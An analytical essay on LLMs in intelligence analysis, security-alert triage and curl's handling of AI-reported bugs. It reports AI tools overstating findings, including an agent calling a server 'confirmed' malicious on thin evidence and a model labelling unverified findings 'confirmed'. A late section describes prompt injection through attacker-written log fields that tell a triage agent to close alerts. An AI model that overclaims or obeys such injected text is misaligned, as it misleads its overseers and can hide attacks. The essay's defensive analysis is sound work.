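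Both findings concern users of LLMs in general. Trained analysts may be more careful, since their job includes doubting sources, but they also work under pressures that volunteers in a study do not. Some long-serving intelligence officials, including supporters of AI, told CNN that the technology had increased pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Several sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That is plausible, but experienced analysts may also trust the tools too much, since experiments with other kinds of automation have found complacency in experts as well as novices.

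### From a specialist tool to a million users

US intelligence agencies used generative AI before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2024) reports that in 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power used it in a Defense Intelligence Agency operation called Sable Spear to summarise evidence for potential criminal cases. This was a specialist project with a narrow task.

By 2026, the Pentagon wanted all of its three million staff to have access to leading AI models. Its platform GenAI.mil lets them "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery", according to the official description quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for research and formatting, but CNN did not establish whether the analyst used this platform. The CIA has also moved beyond summaries, and in 2026 it described AI "co-workers" and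 a first AI-generated report.

More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar. Thirty million prompts would be about 23 per person, so many users may have had little practice at spotting the tool's mistakes. Even if only one in a million of those prompts led to a false statement in a formal report, there would be 30 such reports in five months.

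How often AI-assisted intelligence reports contain such errors is unknown. One of CNN's sources said that the ship was not an isolated case, but CNN gave no count of similar errors or of correct AI-assisted reports. This case shows that a false report can pass through the system and set off an armed operation, but a single case can't establish a rate. Measuring the rate would require a sample of AI-assisted reports whose claims can be checked, such as claims about the cargo of ships that inspectors later searched. It would also require a comparable sample of reports written without AI, since those contain errors too.

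Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. This allows offices to experiment, but an officer who receives a report from another command may not know how its analysts use AI or who checked the result. According to Outlook India, a source familiar with military policy told CNN that staff had little guidance on how human oversight should prevent AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops. In the ship episode, several humans were in the loop, beginning with the analyst, and the false report still reached a boarding party.

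### Coverage that people cannot match

The best argument for using LLMs is that agencies collect far more material than people can read. One vendor in Fortune's article claims to process more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages. If each stream produced 100 items a day and a person needed one minute per item, reading them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Between them, they would need to know all 250 languages. Without machines, even fallible ones, nobody would look at most of this material.

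The tools can also work at night and notice changes quickly. Rhombus Power told Fortune that it alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations. According to Fortune, the company also used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is little evidence of calibration unless the company also publishes its other forecasts, because a system that often predicts invasions will occasionally be right.

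US officials also argue that the US must adopt AI at least as fast as China, which might otherwise make decisions faster in a war. Speed is valuable when the information is right, for example if it lets a ship's crew react to a missile launch. But AI also lets people "get to a bad idea faster", as one of CNN's sources put it, and false information is more dangerous when people have less time to notice the mistake before they act on it.

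In their letter, the senators wrote that standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency whose analysts use LLMs could guarantee this, and human analysts make errors too. A more realistic rule would require more checking when an error could do more harm. The harm is usually small if a chatbot mistranslates one of a thousand news articles in a background summary, but if its claim could lead to an armed boarding, a person should read the documents behind it before anyone plans the operation.

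Such a rule is compatible with the argument about coverage, which supports using an LLM to pick one suspicious ship out of thousands because no group of people could read every manifest and intercept. Once the LLM has picked a ship, the relevant documents may be few enough for one analyst to read in an afternoon, with help from an engineer who knows the equipment. Such boardings are rare, so the rule would add little work. However, it would not help find a ship with a real nuclear cargo that the LLM had missed.

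## Sorting security alerts with language models

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) decide whether to close or investigate hundreds or thousands of alerts a day, so they can't read every document behind each decision, as someone can for a rare event like an armed boarding. Many SOCs are therefore trying LLMs for part of this work. If an LLM closes an alert about a real attack, the attack continues, and usually nobody learns of the mistake until the damage appears.

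### What reaches the queue

An organisation's computers, firewalls, email servers and login systems log events such as a program starting, a failed password or a connection to an outside address. A central program called a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the logs and applies detection rules. One rule might raise an alert when an account fails to log in 50 times in a minute, and another when a computer contacts an address that attackers have used. Junior analysts usually see the alerts first, close those they judge harmless and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues.

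In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the training organisation SANS, Fuchs (2026) reports that large companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day. Two thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams in a SANS survey could not keep pace, and many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. The retailer Target suffered a large data theft in 2013 even though its security software had raised alerts, and *CORTEX* (2025) cites this as an example of real warnings being missed among many other alerts.

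Most of the noise comes from rules that work as intended. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a real SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them (about 2 to 13 a day) belonged to true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on legitimate business activity, such as an administrator running a script on many computers at night. A better rule often can't distinguish that administrator from an intruder who has stolen his password, because both produce the same log entries.

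Staff can reduce false alarms by narrowing a rule, for example to exclude the administrator's account. This is riskier than closing his alerts one by one, because the exclusion hides every later alert about that account, including those an intruder would cause.

### One alert, by hand and with an agent

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes the work of junior analysts in a university security operations center, where two of the three had done the job themselves. In one case from November 2025, a rule triggered an alert that a computer on the network had contacted a server linked to a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely.

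To handle such an alert by hand, an analyst searches the network logs for the connection and looks up the server on VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of dozens of security tools. The analyst then finds the computer's internal address in a second set of logs, the device that had that address at the time in a third, and the device's owner in a staff directory. The analyst writes a report and either closes the alert or passes it on. Each step uses a different program, and the analyst copies the results from one to the next.

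The researchers built an agent, an LLM that chooses and runs such searches itself. They used an open model on the SOC's own machines so that no data left the network. The agent ran five searches for the backdoor alert and wrote a report that called the computer "likely compromised" and recommended isolating it. The recommendation was reasonable, but the report also described the server as "confirmed" malicious when only 17 of 95 tools on VirusTotal had flagged it. None of the five searches covered what was running on the computer. A reviewer would have to read the evidence below the conclusion to notice either problem.

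In another case, the agent first got the answer wrong. A rule had flagged a web request as a possible attack on a database because it contained the word "reverse", which is also the name of a database function. The agent relied on the rule and on VirusTotal's assessment of the sender, classified the request as malicious and recommended isolating the web server. An analyst then told it to look at the request itself. The request was for an ordinary picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. The analyst's check worked because it brought in evidence the agent had not examined.

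Analysts need some evidence that is not in any log. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, point out that analysts also consider which machines matter to the business and how its users normally behave, but have often never written this knowledge down. The researchers want analysts to treat an agent as an apprentice, asking for evidence for its suggestions and correcting its mistakes.

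Sometimes the only way to settle an alert is to ask the employee. For *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months with a company's SOC, where analysts often had to ask users whether they had carried out the activity in the logs. Replies could be slow because the company operated in several countries, and staff sometimes had to lock an account over what turned out to be a false alarm. An LLM can gather logs faster, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a reply from an employee in another time zone.

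### What analysts asked GPT-4

The longest field record of analysts using an LLM comes from *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025). They examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts were volunteers and could use the model for any work task as long as they entered no confidential data.

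In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command in a log does. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% were requests for a verdict, all from seven analysts.

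Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. That may be true, but GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet in this study, so it could rarely have given a well-founded verdict. The analysts may also have received verdicts without asking, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next. If such an explanation is wrong, it can lead the analyst to the wrong decision, even though the analyst formally makes that decision alone.

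The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether analysts worked faster or better with them. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries.

### Two half-hours of logs

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how well LLMs give the verdicts that triaging alerts requires. The three work at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They took two 30-minute stretches of logs from the same web server in the AIT Log Data Set, a public research collection. During one, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in, while the other contained no attack. For both, they invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

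The study used four small, cheap models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. In the simple version, a model received the alert and a single summary of the network logs, which gave the number of events and the most frequent warnings and addresses. The model had to answer "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

The staged version divided the work into steps:

1. A model read the same summary and chose up to four searches from a fixed list. It could add one search of its own, and had to pick keywords to look for in the other logs.
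2. Ordinary software ran the searches, with limits that kept the model from changing any data.
3. The model summarised the results.
4. In a separate call, the model read this summary and gave a verdict or asked for a second round of searches.

Each model went through each version 100 times per stretch of logs. The table adds up the four models' results.

| Version and logs | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
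|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, attack | 0 | 136 | 264 |
| Simple, no attack | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| Staged, attack | 370 | 7 | 23 |
| Staged, no attack | 2 | 226 | 172 |

With the simple version, no model identified the attack. According to the paper's text, they all called it benign, but in its results about two thirds of the verdicts were "uncertain". The difference matters because a SOC sends uncertain alerts to an analyst and closes benign ones. With the staged version, the models identified the attack in 93% of runs and wrongly dismissed it in 2%. In 400 runs without an attack, they raised only two false alarms but left 43% of the runs for a person to judge.

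The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but labelled every harmless run uncertain, so it would not have closed any alerts. Gemma labelled everything benign in the simple version and still dismissed the attack in four of 100 staged runs.

The results are weak evidence of how often such a system would be right in a real SOC. Running a model 100 times on the same logs measures its consistency, not how well it would handle other logs, and the researchers tested only one attack and one quiet period. They had also told the models to look for repeated login failures and scanning, which is what this attack consisted of. They describe the system as a proof of concept.

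The experiment can't separate the benefit of structure from the benefit of more evidence, because the simple version never saw the detailed logs. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* nevertheless describes both versions as having the same data, and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. Structure probably helps, since *SherAgent* (2026) reports critical shortcomings in an agent that could search logs but had only a broad outline of how to investigate. A fairer test would give one model the raw search results without the stages.

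### Time saved and time spent checking

Banstola and colleagues measured how much time their agent saved and presented the results at WOSOC 2026, a workshop on SOC operations. They handled each of eight real alerts twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. Using the agent was faster for seven alerts, and they reported an average time saving of about 40%.

Their own times give a smaller saving. The eight alerts took 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, or 36% less. The agent cut the time by 56% when the researcher had already solved the alert by hand, but by only 4% when the agent went first. Neither figure is a fair estimate, because whoever handles an alert a second time already knows the answer. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. These averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, but there were only four of each, and they involved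 different alerts.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested a tool they had built. They timed the work but did not report how many verdicts were right, so a researcher who accepted the agent's report too readily would have counted as a success.

Practitioners disagree about how much time LLMs save. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the security conference SOUPS, analysed 892 posts made on Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 64 posts that gave an opinion on efficiency, 54 were positive, but 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative. One analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another complained that correcting the LLM took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents.

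Both accounts could be accurate. An LLM saves time when an analyst can check its output faster than they could produce it themselves, as with a short script that either runs or fails. Checking a closed alert can mean repeating the investigation. This may explain why posts about LLMs already in use mentioned scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%) more often than triage and incident response (18%). Only five posts described fully autonomous systems, one of which could isolate computers and disable accounts. The researchers could not verify who wrote the posts, and Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than most analysts.

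The posts also raised a longer-term problem. Analysts learn to recognise attacks by handling simple alerts, the ones companies most want to automate. If LLMs take over this work, there may be fewer experienced people to review what the LLMs do.

### About 110 missed attacks a year

The value of an agent that closes alerts depends on which alerts it leaves for analysts and which it wrongly closes. In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, six of them real and each from a separate attack. The agent closes 90% of the harmless alerts and 5% of the real ones.

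| Alerts per day | Harmless | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 2,994 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Closed by the agent | 2,694.6 | 0.3 | 2,694.9 |
| Left for analysts | 299.4 | 5.7 | 305.1 |

At ten minutes each, reading all 3,000 alerts would take 500 hours a day. Reading only the 305 that the agent leaves open takes 51 hours, or a day's work for six to seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. But the agent wrongly closes an average of 0.3 real alerts a day, so the SOC misses about 110 attacks a year.

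The team may miss more attacks without the agent. If it could read only half of the alerts, and chose them at random, it would miss three attacks a day, or about 1,100 a year. Real teams do better because they read the most serious-looking alerts first, but they also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC whose analysts are right 90% of the time. When they review every alert instead of a small share, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also falls from 97% to 89%. If analysts in the example wrongly closed one in ten of the real alerts they read, they would miss another 208 attacks a year, almost twice as many as the agent misses.

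When threats are rare, the share of closures that are correct is as poor a guide as overall accuracy. It is 99.99% for this agent, but an agent that closed every alert without examining it would still score 99.8%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore also reports the share of attacks missed and the share of alerts left for analysts, and a buyer needs all three figures.

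Analysts could check some of the closed alerts as a safeguard. If they check 100 a day at random, they see about one in 27, and so find about four of the 110 attacks missed in a year. At ten minutes per alert, this takes about 6,100 hours a year, or 1,500 hours for each attack found. This estimate assumes that the analysts stay attentive while seeing roughly 9,000 harmless alerts for every real one.

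The audit also measures the miss rate poorly. If it found four attacks, the total missed that year could be anywhere from about 30 to 280, at the 95% confidence level. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a SOC where only 0.01% of alerts were real. At that rate, the same audit would find one missed attack every five years. Managers could truthfully report that a person reviews 100 of the agent's decisions every day and still learn almost nothing about the attacks it misses.

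### Better checks on closed alerts

Planted attacks measure misses far more efficiently than random audits. A tester imitates an attack, for example by logging in to a test account from an unusual country and copying files, then checks whether the agent closes the resulting alert. Since the tester knows the right answer, nobody has to search through harmless alerts for mistakes. If a SOC planted 200 attacks a year and the agent closed ten, its miss rate for these attacks would probably be between 2% and 9%. The random audit could only place the rate between about 1% and 13%, even after 36,500 checks.

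If the analysts don't know which attacks the testers planted, the test also shows whether they check the agent's recommendations, which few other methods can do. An analyst who approves every recommendation would soon close the alert for a planted attack that the agent had misjudged.

However, testers can plant only attacks they have thought of. An agent may recognise a well-known attack tool but miss an intruder who uses only a stolen password and the company's own software. The tests need to change regularly, or the SOC will end up tuning its agent to pass them.

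Analysts can also find more real attacks by choosing which closed alerts to check. Suppose alerts about administrators' accounts and important servers make up a tenth of the closed alerts but contain half of the missed attacks. Using all 100 daily checks on this group would find about 20 missed attacks a year instead of four. Analysts would then never check the alerts containing the other half, so it is better to keep some checks random. With 80 checks in the risky group and 20 random checks among the rest, the SOC would still find about 17 a year.

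The agent's confidence is a poor guide to which alerts are risky. In the Oslo experiment, for example, nobody had tested whether the models' confidence scores were calibrated. Reviewing only the closures with the lowest scores would miss any attack that the agent had confidently dismissed. The importance of the computer or account is a better criterion because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

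After confirming an attack, analysts can also search for earlier alerts about the same computers and accounts and see which ones the agent closed. This takes little work, but it finds only misses connected to attacks already discovered. Correcting these misses matters most for systems that learn from past decisions. *CORTEX* describes one such system, AACT, which closes alerts by imitating what analysts did before. If they mistakenly closed alerts about a certain kind of attack, AACT may learn to do the same.

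### Closing, isolating and disabling

An agent can also act against a suspected attack, for example by isolating a computer from the network or disabling an account. Whether it should do so without a person's approval depends largely on how easily someone could reverse a mistake.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | How to reverse it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | The attack continues | Reopen the alert, if the logs still exist | Often nobody until the damage appears |
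| Isolating a computer | An employee can't work, or a whole service stops | Reconnect it within minutes | The user or customers, usually quickly |
| Disabling an account | Its owner loses email and files, and automatic jobs may fail | Enable the account and rerun the jobs | The owner at the next login |

Reversibility is a good test for automatic action only if it also accounts for how soon someone would discover a mistake. Closing an alert looks like the safest of the three actions because reopening it takes one click and nobody loses access to anything. But a wrongly closed alert can go unnoticed because it gives nobody a reason to complain, whereas an employee whose laptop has lost its connection will probably call the help desk within minutes.

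The consequences of an action must be reversible too. Reconnecting a hospital's server takes no longer than reconnecting a laptop, but it doesn't undo a delay to surgery. Disabling an administrator's account may lock out the person who could reverse other mistakes.

By this standard, a SOC could reasonably let software isolate an ordinary office laptop and immediately call an analyst to confirm or reverse the decision, which would put a human on the loop. For servers that many people depend on and for administrators' accounts, a person should normally approve the action first. Automatically closing alerts is acceptable if the SOC uses planted attacks and targeted checks to find the errors that no user will report. Permanently narrowing a detection rule deserves more caution than closing any single alert.

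### Faster attacks and text that attackers write

The main argument for automatic action is speed. An intruder with a stolen password may copy files within minutes. The researchers in the university SOC needed 16 minutes on average to handle an alert for the first time by hand, and in a busy SOC an alert may wait for hours before anyone handles it. Attackers can also use AI to automate their work, including the search for software flaws. Software can isolate a computer in seconds, but if a person must approve this first, the files may already be stolen.

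This argument applies only once the attack has been detected. *CORTEX* cites an IBM report that put the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. When most of that time passes before anyone notices the intruder, saving 16 minutes on the response makes little difference, and catching more missed alerts would help more.

Agents that act automatically also isolate more harmless computers. If an agent in the example isolated a computer for every alert it didn't close, it would isolate 299 harmless computers a day to stop fewer than six attacks. To avoid this, it would have to act only on alerts it judged "malicious". At the rates from the Oslo experiment, which are far too uncertain to rely on, it would then isolate about 15 harmless computers a day and stop five or six attacks. That is about three harmless computers for each attack stopped, which might be acceptable for employees' computers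 but not for hospital servers.

Attackers can make these errors more frequent, because they write part of what the agent reads. Logs contain user names, web addresses and file names that outsiders have typed. An attacker could use one of these fields to claim that the activity is an authorised test and to tell the agent to close the alert. Eilertsen and colleagues name this technique, called prompt injection, as a risk their system does not yet address. The limits on the system's searches would stop the agent from altering data, but the injected text could still influence its verdict.

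An attacker might also want the agent to overreact. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how outsiders could manipulate automatic defences into disrupting the organisation they protect. The picture called "Reverse(1)" shows a case in which a single harmless request led the agent to recommend isolating a web server. If the agent had been able to act alone, it could have taken the server offline, and anyone able to send such requests could have shut down the website without breaking into anything.

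Enriquez calls for limits that reflect how much access an account or system has. The SOC can enforce these in ordinary software, which doesn't interpret log text, so text in a log can't override them. For instance, the software could refuse to isolate any server on a protected list, or stop after ten isolations an hour until a person approves more. Such a cap limits the damage from a manipulated agent, but an attacker who knew about it could use it up by triggering ten false alarms first. The SOC would therefore also need an analyst on duty who can respond when the software reaches the cap.

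## Checking software flaws reported by AI

A reported software flaw is easier to check than a suspected intrusion in last night's logins, which can't be rerun, because a reviewer can often run the program and watch it fail. AI tools now report such flaws in large numbers. The reports are checked by maintainers, the programmers who look after a piece of software and decide what goes into it. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer who founded and leads curl, has described this work in unusual detail. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions and has an estimated thirty billion installations.

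### From a claim to a release

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. A report might claim that a certain server reply makes curl crash. The maintainers try to reproduce the crash, then decide whether it is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and how severe it is. They write a patch (a code change that fixes the problem), test it and work out which versions contain the flaw. Finally, they publish a new release with an advisory, a written explanation for users.

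Software can do part of this work, but not all of it.

| Step | What software can check | What a maintainer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Whether the program fails as the report claims | Whether the documentation already warns of this behaviour |
| Severity | Very little | Whether anyone uses the program this way, and what an attacker would gain |
| Patch | Whether the failure disappears | Whether the patch removes the cause, and whether similar code has the same flaw |
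| Testing | Whether existing tests still pass | Whether the tests cover what users rely on |
| Release | Which versions fail | How soon to publish, and what to tell users |

Some 200 automated jobs test each change that outsiders propose to curl's code. Stenberg (2026) explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that nobody has to look at a change until it passes these tests. A report written in prose goes through no such filter, so a person has to read it.

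### Thirty hours of review per real flaw

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. At first, more than 15% of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the reports cURL received in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop". He suspected that AI had also misled the people who submitted many others. In RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, he said that the AI had often made something up, such as a function that did not exist. A maintainer had to work through a confident technical argument to find the error.

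Three or four members of curl's security team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, so a report took at least 1.5 hours of work. At that minimum, finding one real vulnerability takes 10 hours of review if 15% of reports are real and 30 hours if 5% are. If four people spend three hours each and 5% of reports are real, it takes 240 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could use up all of a volunteer's time for the week.

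Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports. Earlier that month, seven reports had arrived within sixteen hours. Some described genuine bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. Money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne, the company whose website handled the reports, found no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails.

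### Four hundred suspected bugs

While these reports were arriving, curl also received some very useful ones from people using AI. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this as the first accurate report curl had received that seemed to come from AI. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 potential problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. His later lists and those of Stanislav Fort from the security company Aisle brought the total to more than 400. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list and found few complete false alarms.

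Rogers writes in *Retrospective* that he had tested most of the AI scanners on the market, partly on code with known flaws. He therefore had some idea of which tools worked before he sent anything. Three of the four findings that Stenberg published as examples name the file at fault, and two of those also give the exact lines. In one of the four, a comment in the code said that callers could leave out a certain value, but the code would crash without it. A maintainer can check that by reading a few lines. The tool had correctly spotted the contradiction, and the maintainers decided that the error was in the comment, not the code.

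Rogers also presented his findings as potential problems of any size, whereas the bounty paid only for vulnerabilities and so rewarded exaggeration. This difference makes the success rates hard to compare. About a quarter of his first list led to fixes, but Stenberg expected only "one or two actual security flaws" among them, according to a note quoted in Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. If only security flaws counted, as they did under the bounty, the list's success rate would be 1% at best, lower than that of the reports that made Stenberg end the bounty. The maintainers still welcomed the list, because each item was quick to check and a correct one usually gave them something to fix.

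### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that used LLMs to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The rules prohibited human help. The scoring rewarded systems for proving that a vulnerability existed and for patching it correctly, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second.

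The organisers planted 70 new flaws in 54 million lines of code so that they could count misses as well as finds. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%, apparently because it divides by the 63 challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* instead of the 70 planted flaws. The page also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but that share would be 80% (43 of 54).

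The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. They produced 11 patches for these, all in Java, three of them without a proof that the flaw existed. Nobody knows how many other real flaws the software contained, so the detection rate for such flaws is unknown.

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of another tool's report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. Computing and LLMs cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws found, which is 33 times the cost per task. That may still be cheap, but it excludes the cost of building the systems and the time maintainers later spent on the results.

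After the final, DARPA set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important open-source software, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Better reports, and more of them

Invented reports to curl had almost stopped by spring 2026. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, although almost every report now involved AI. Stenberg dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne after briefly taking reports elsewhere. By then the bounty had ended and AI tools had improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Ending the bounty didn't reduce the number of reports. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up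 2026 summary*).

Curl's maintainers have had two batches of findings from Anthropic to sort through. The first came in May from a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The second came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Curl applied to join in late October, and the first findings arrived on 5 November. Stenberg gives the verdicts on that batch in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

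| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Mythos had labelled its five findings "confirmed", but only the model had confirmed them. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems, though most were too minor to count as vulnerabilities. The 11% confirmed as vulnerabilities in November isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% in April, because curl had recently raised its threshold for a vulnerability.

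After the Mythos scan, Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, so the easier bugs were gone. But the scan also seems to have missed a lot, and its short report did not mean that little was left to find. By 12 June, curl had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE (2026) claims to have found six new ones, including the oldest ever reported in curl.

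His verdict also came before an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year.

### Finding, checking and fixing

Anthropic's figures for Mythos suggest that fixing flaws takes longest. The first three rows below come from an article reposted by longform.social, and the rest come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026).

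| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated high or critical in open-source software | 6,202 |
| Six outside security firms had assessed | 1,752 |
| The firms judged valid | 1,587 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 22 May 2026 | 1,596 |
| Maintainers had patched by then, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 |

The dashboard may not cover the same flaws as the first three rows, but maintainers had patched only 6% of the flaws reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the main bottleneck. Part of the gap between reported and patched flaws was due to delay, since the project was less than two months old. But after five months, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed findings.

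VulnCheck also found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, so it questions Anthropic's claim that over 90% are valid. The count doesn't refute that claim, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw. However, "valid" may mean only that an outside firm correctly confirmed that a bug exists, and the maintainers can still be correct in deciding that it isn't a vulnerability.

At curl, too, fixing takes longer than checking. The maintainers reached initial verdicts on all 45 OSS Scanner findings within days, but eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. They received the high-severity vulnerability on 15 September and confirmed it within hours, helped by what Stenberg called an "awesome" reproducer (a ready-made program that triggers the fault). Users got the fix on 14 October, and would have waited longer if the maintainers had not shortened the release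 cycle by two weeks.

Checking reports still slows down fixing flaws, because the same few people do both. In July, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month and used some of the time to review a backlog of changes. Companies with paid security staff can cope better. Anthropic says one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, though customers have to install them all.

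### What a reproducer can settle

Stenberg now asks reporters for a reproducer and a short explanation in their own words. If the reproducer doesn't trigger the fault, a maintainer can reject the claim or ask for a better one without studying pages of argument. If the reporter doesn't provide a reproducer, the maintainer has to build one.

The time this saves depends on how the claims are wrong. Suppose 100 reports arrive, 80 of them describe faults that don't exist, and a full review takes 1.5 hours per report. Running 80 reproducers that fail, at five minutes each, takes about 7 hours, and reviewing the other 20 reports takes 30 hours. The total falls from 150 hours to 37.

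The same rule would have saved very little time on the OSS Scanner batch, which came with reproducers. Even if reviewers had immediately rejected the four findings that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, they would have saved less than 6 of the 67.5 hours they spent on the review. The other 41 findings described real faults, so someone who knew curl had to decide how much each one mattered. Stenberg says AI tools can now produce a convincing reproducer from "a prompt or two". This has removed most of the invented claims and left maintainers with the harder ones.

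Many of these faults are harmless in practice. The tools combine curl's many options in ways no real application is likely to use, or find faults that occur every time, which any programmer would notice before releasing an application. On 17 April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was "just a bug", as he reported in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In another case, curl could use the wrong person's password from a file of saved logins. The maintainers rated this flaw low, according to OSV's *password leak with netrc and user in URL* (2026), while Averlon's *CVE-2026-8926* lists it as critical, at 9.1 out of 10. Reproducing the flaw wouldn't settle which rating is right.

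A strict rule requiring a working demonstration would also reject some true claims. AI scanners can read code for rare systems on which the maintainers cannot easily run curl, so a report of a real flaw there may lack a demonstration. In these cases, citing the exact lines of code is a reasonable substitute.

### Patches that pass their tests

One of the 45 OSS Scanner findings described curl's correct behaviour as a vulnerability and proposed a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. A reproducer cannot catch this kind of mistake if it treats the correct behaviour as the failure, because the bad patch then makes the "failure" disappear. The reproducer and the patch come from the same misunderstanding, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the patch is right. Curl's older tests might catch the mistake, but only if one already covers that behaviour.

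A patch can also be correct but incomplete. When curl publishes its fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for omissions in them and similar mistakes elsewhere. Partly for this reason, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public since 26 October, so that outsiders can examine a fix before the release. Attackers can read the same discussions, perhaps for several weeks before users get the new version. Stenberg accepts this risk for lesser flaws and keeps the serious ones private.

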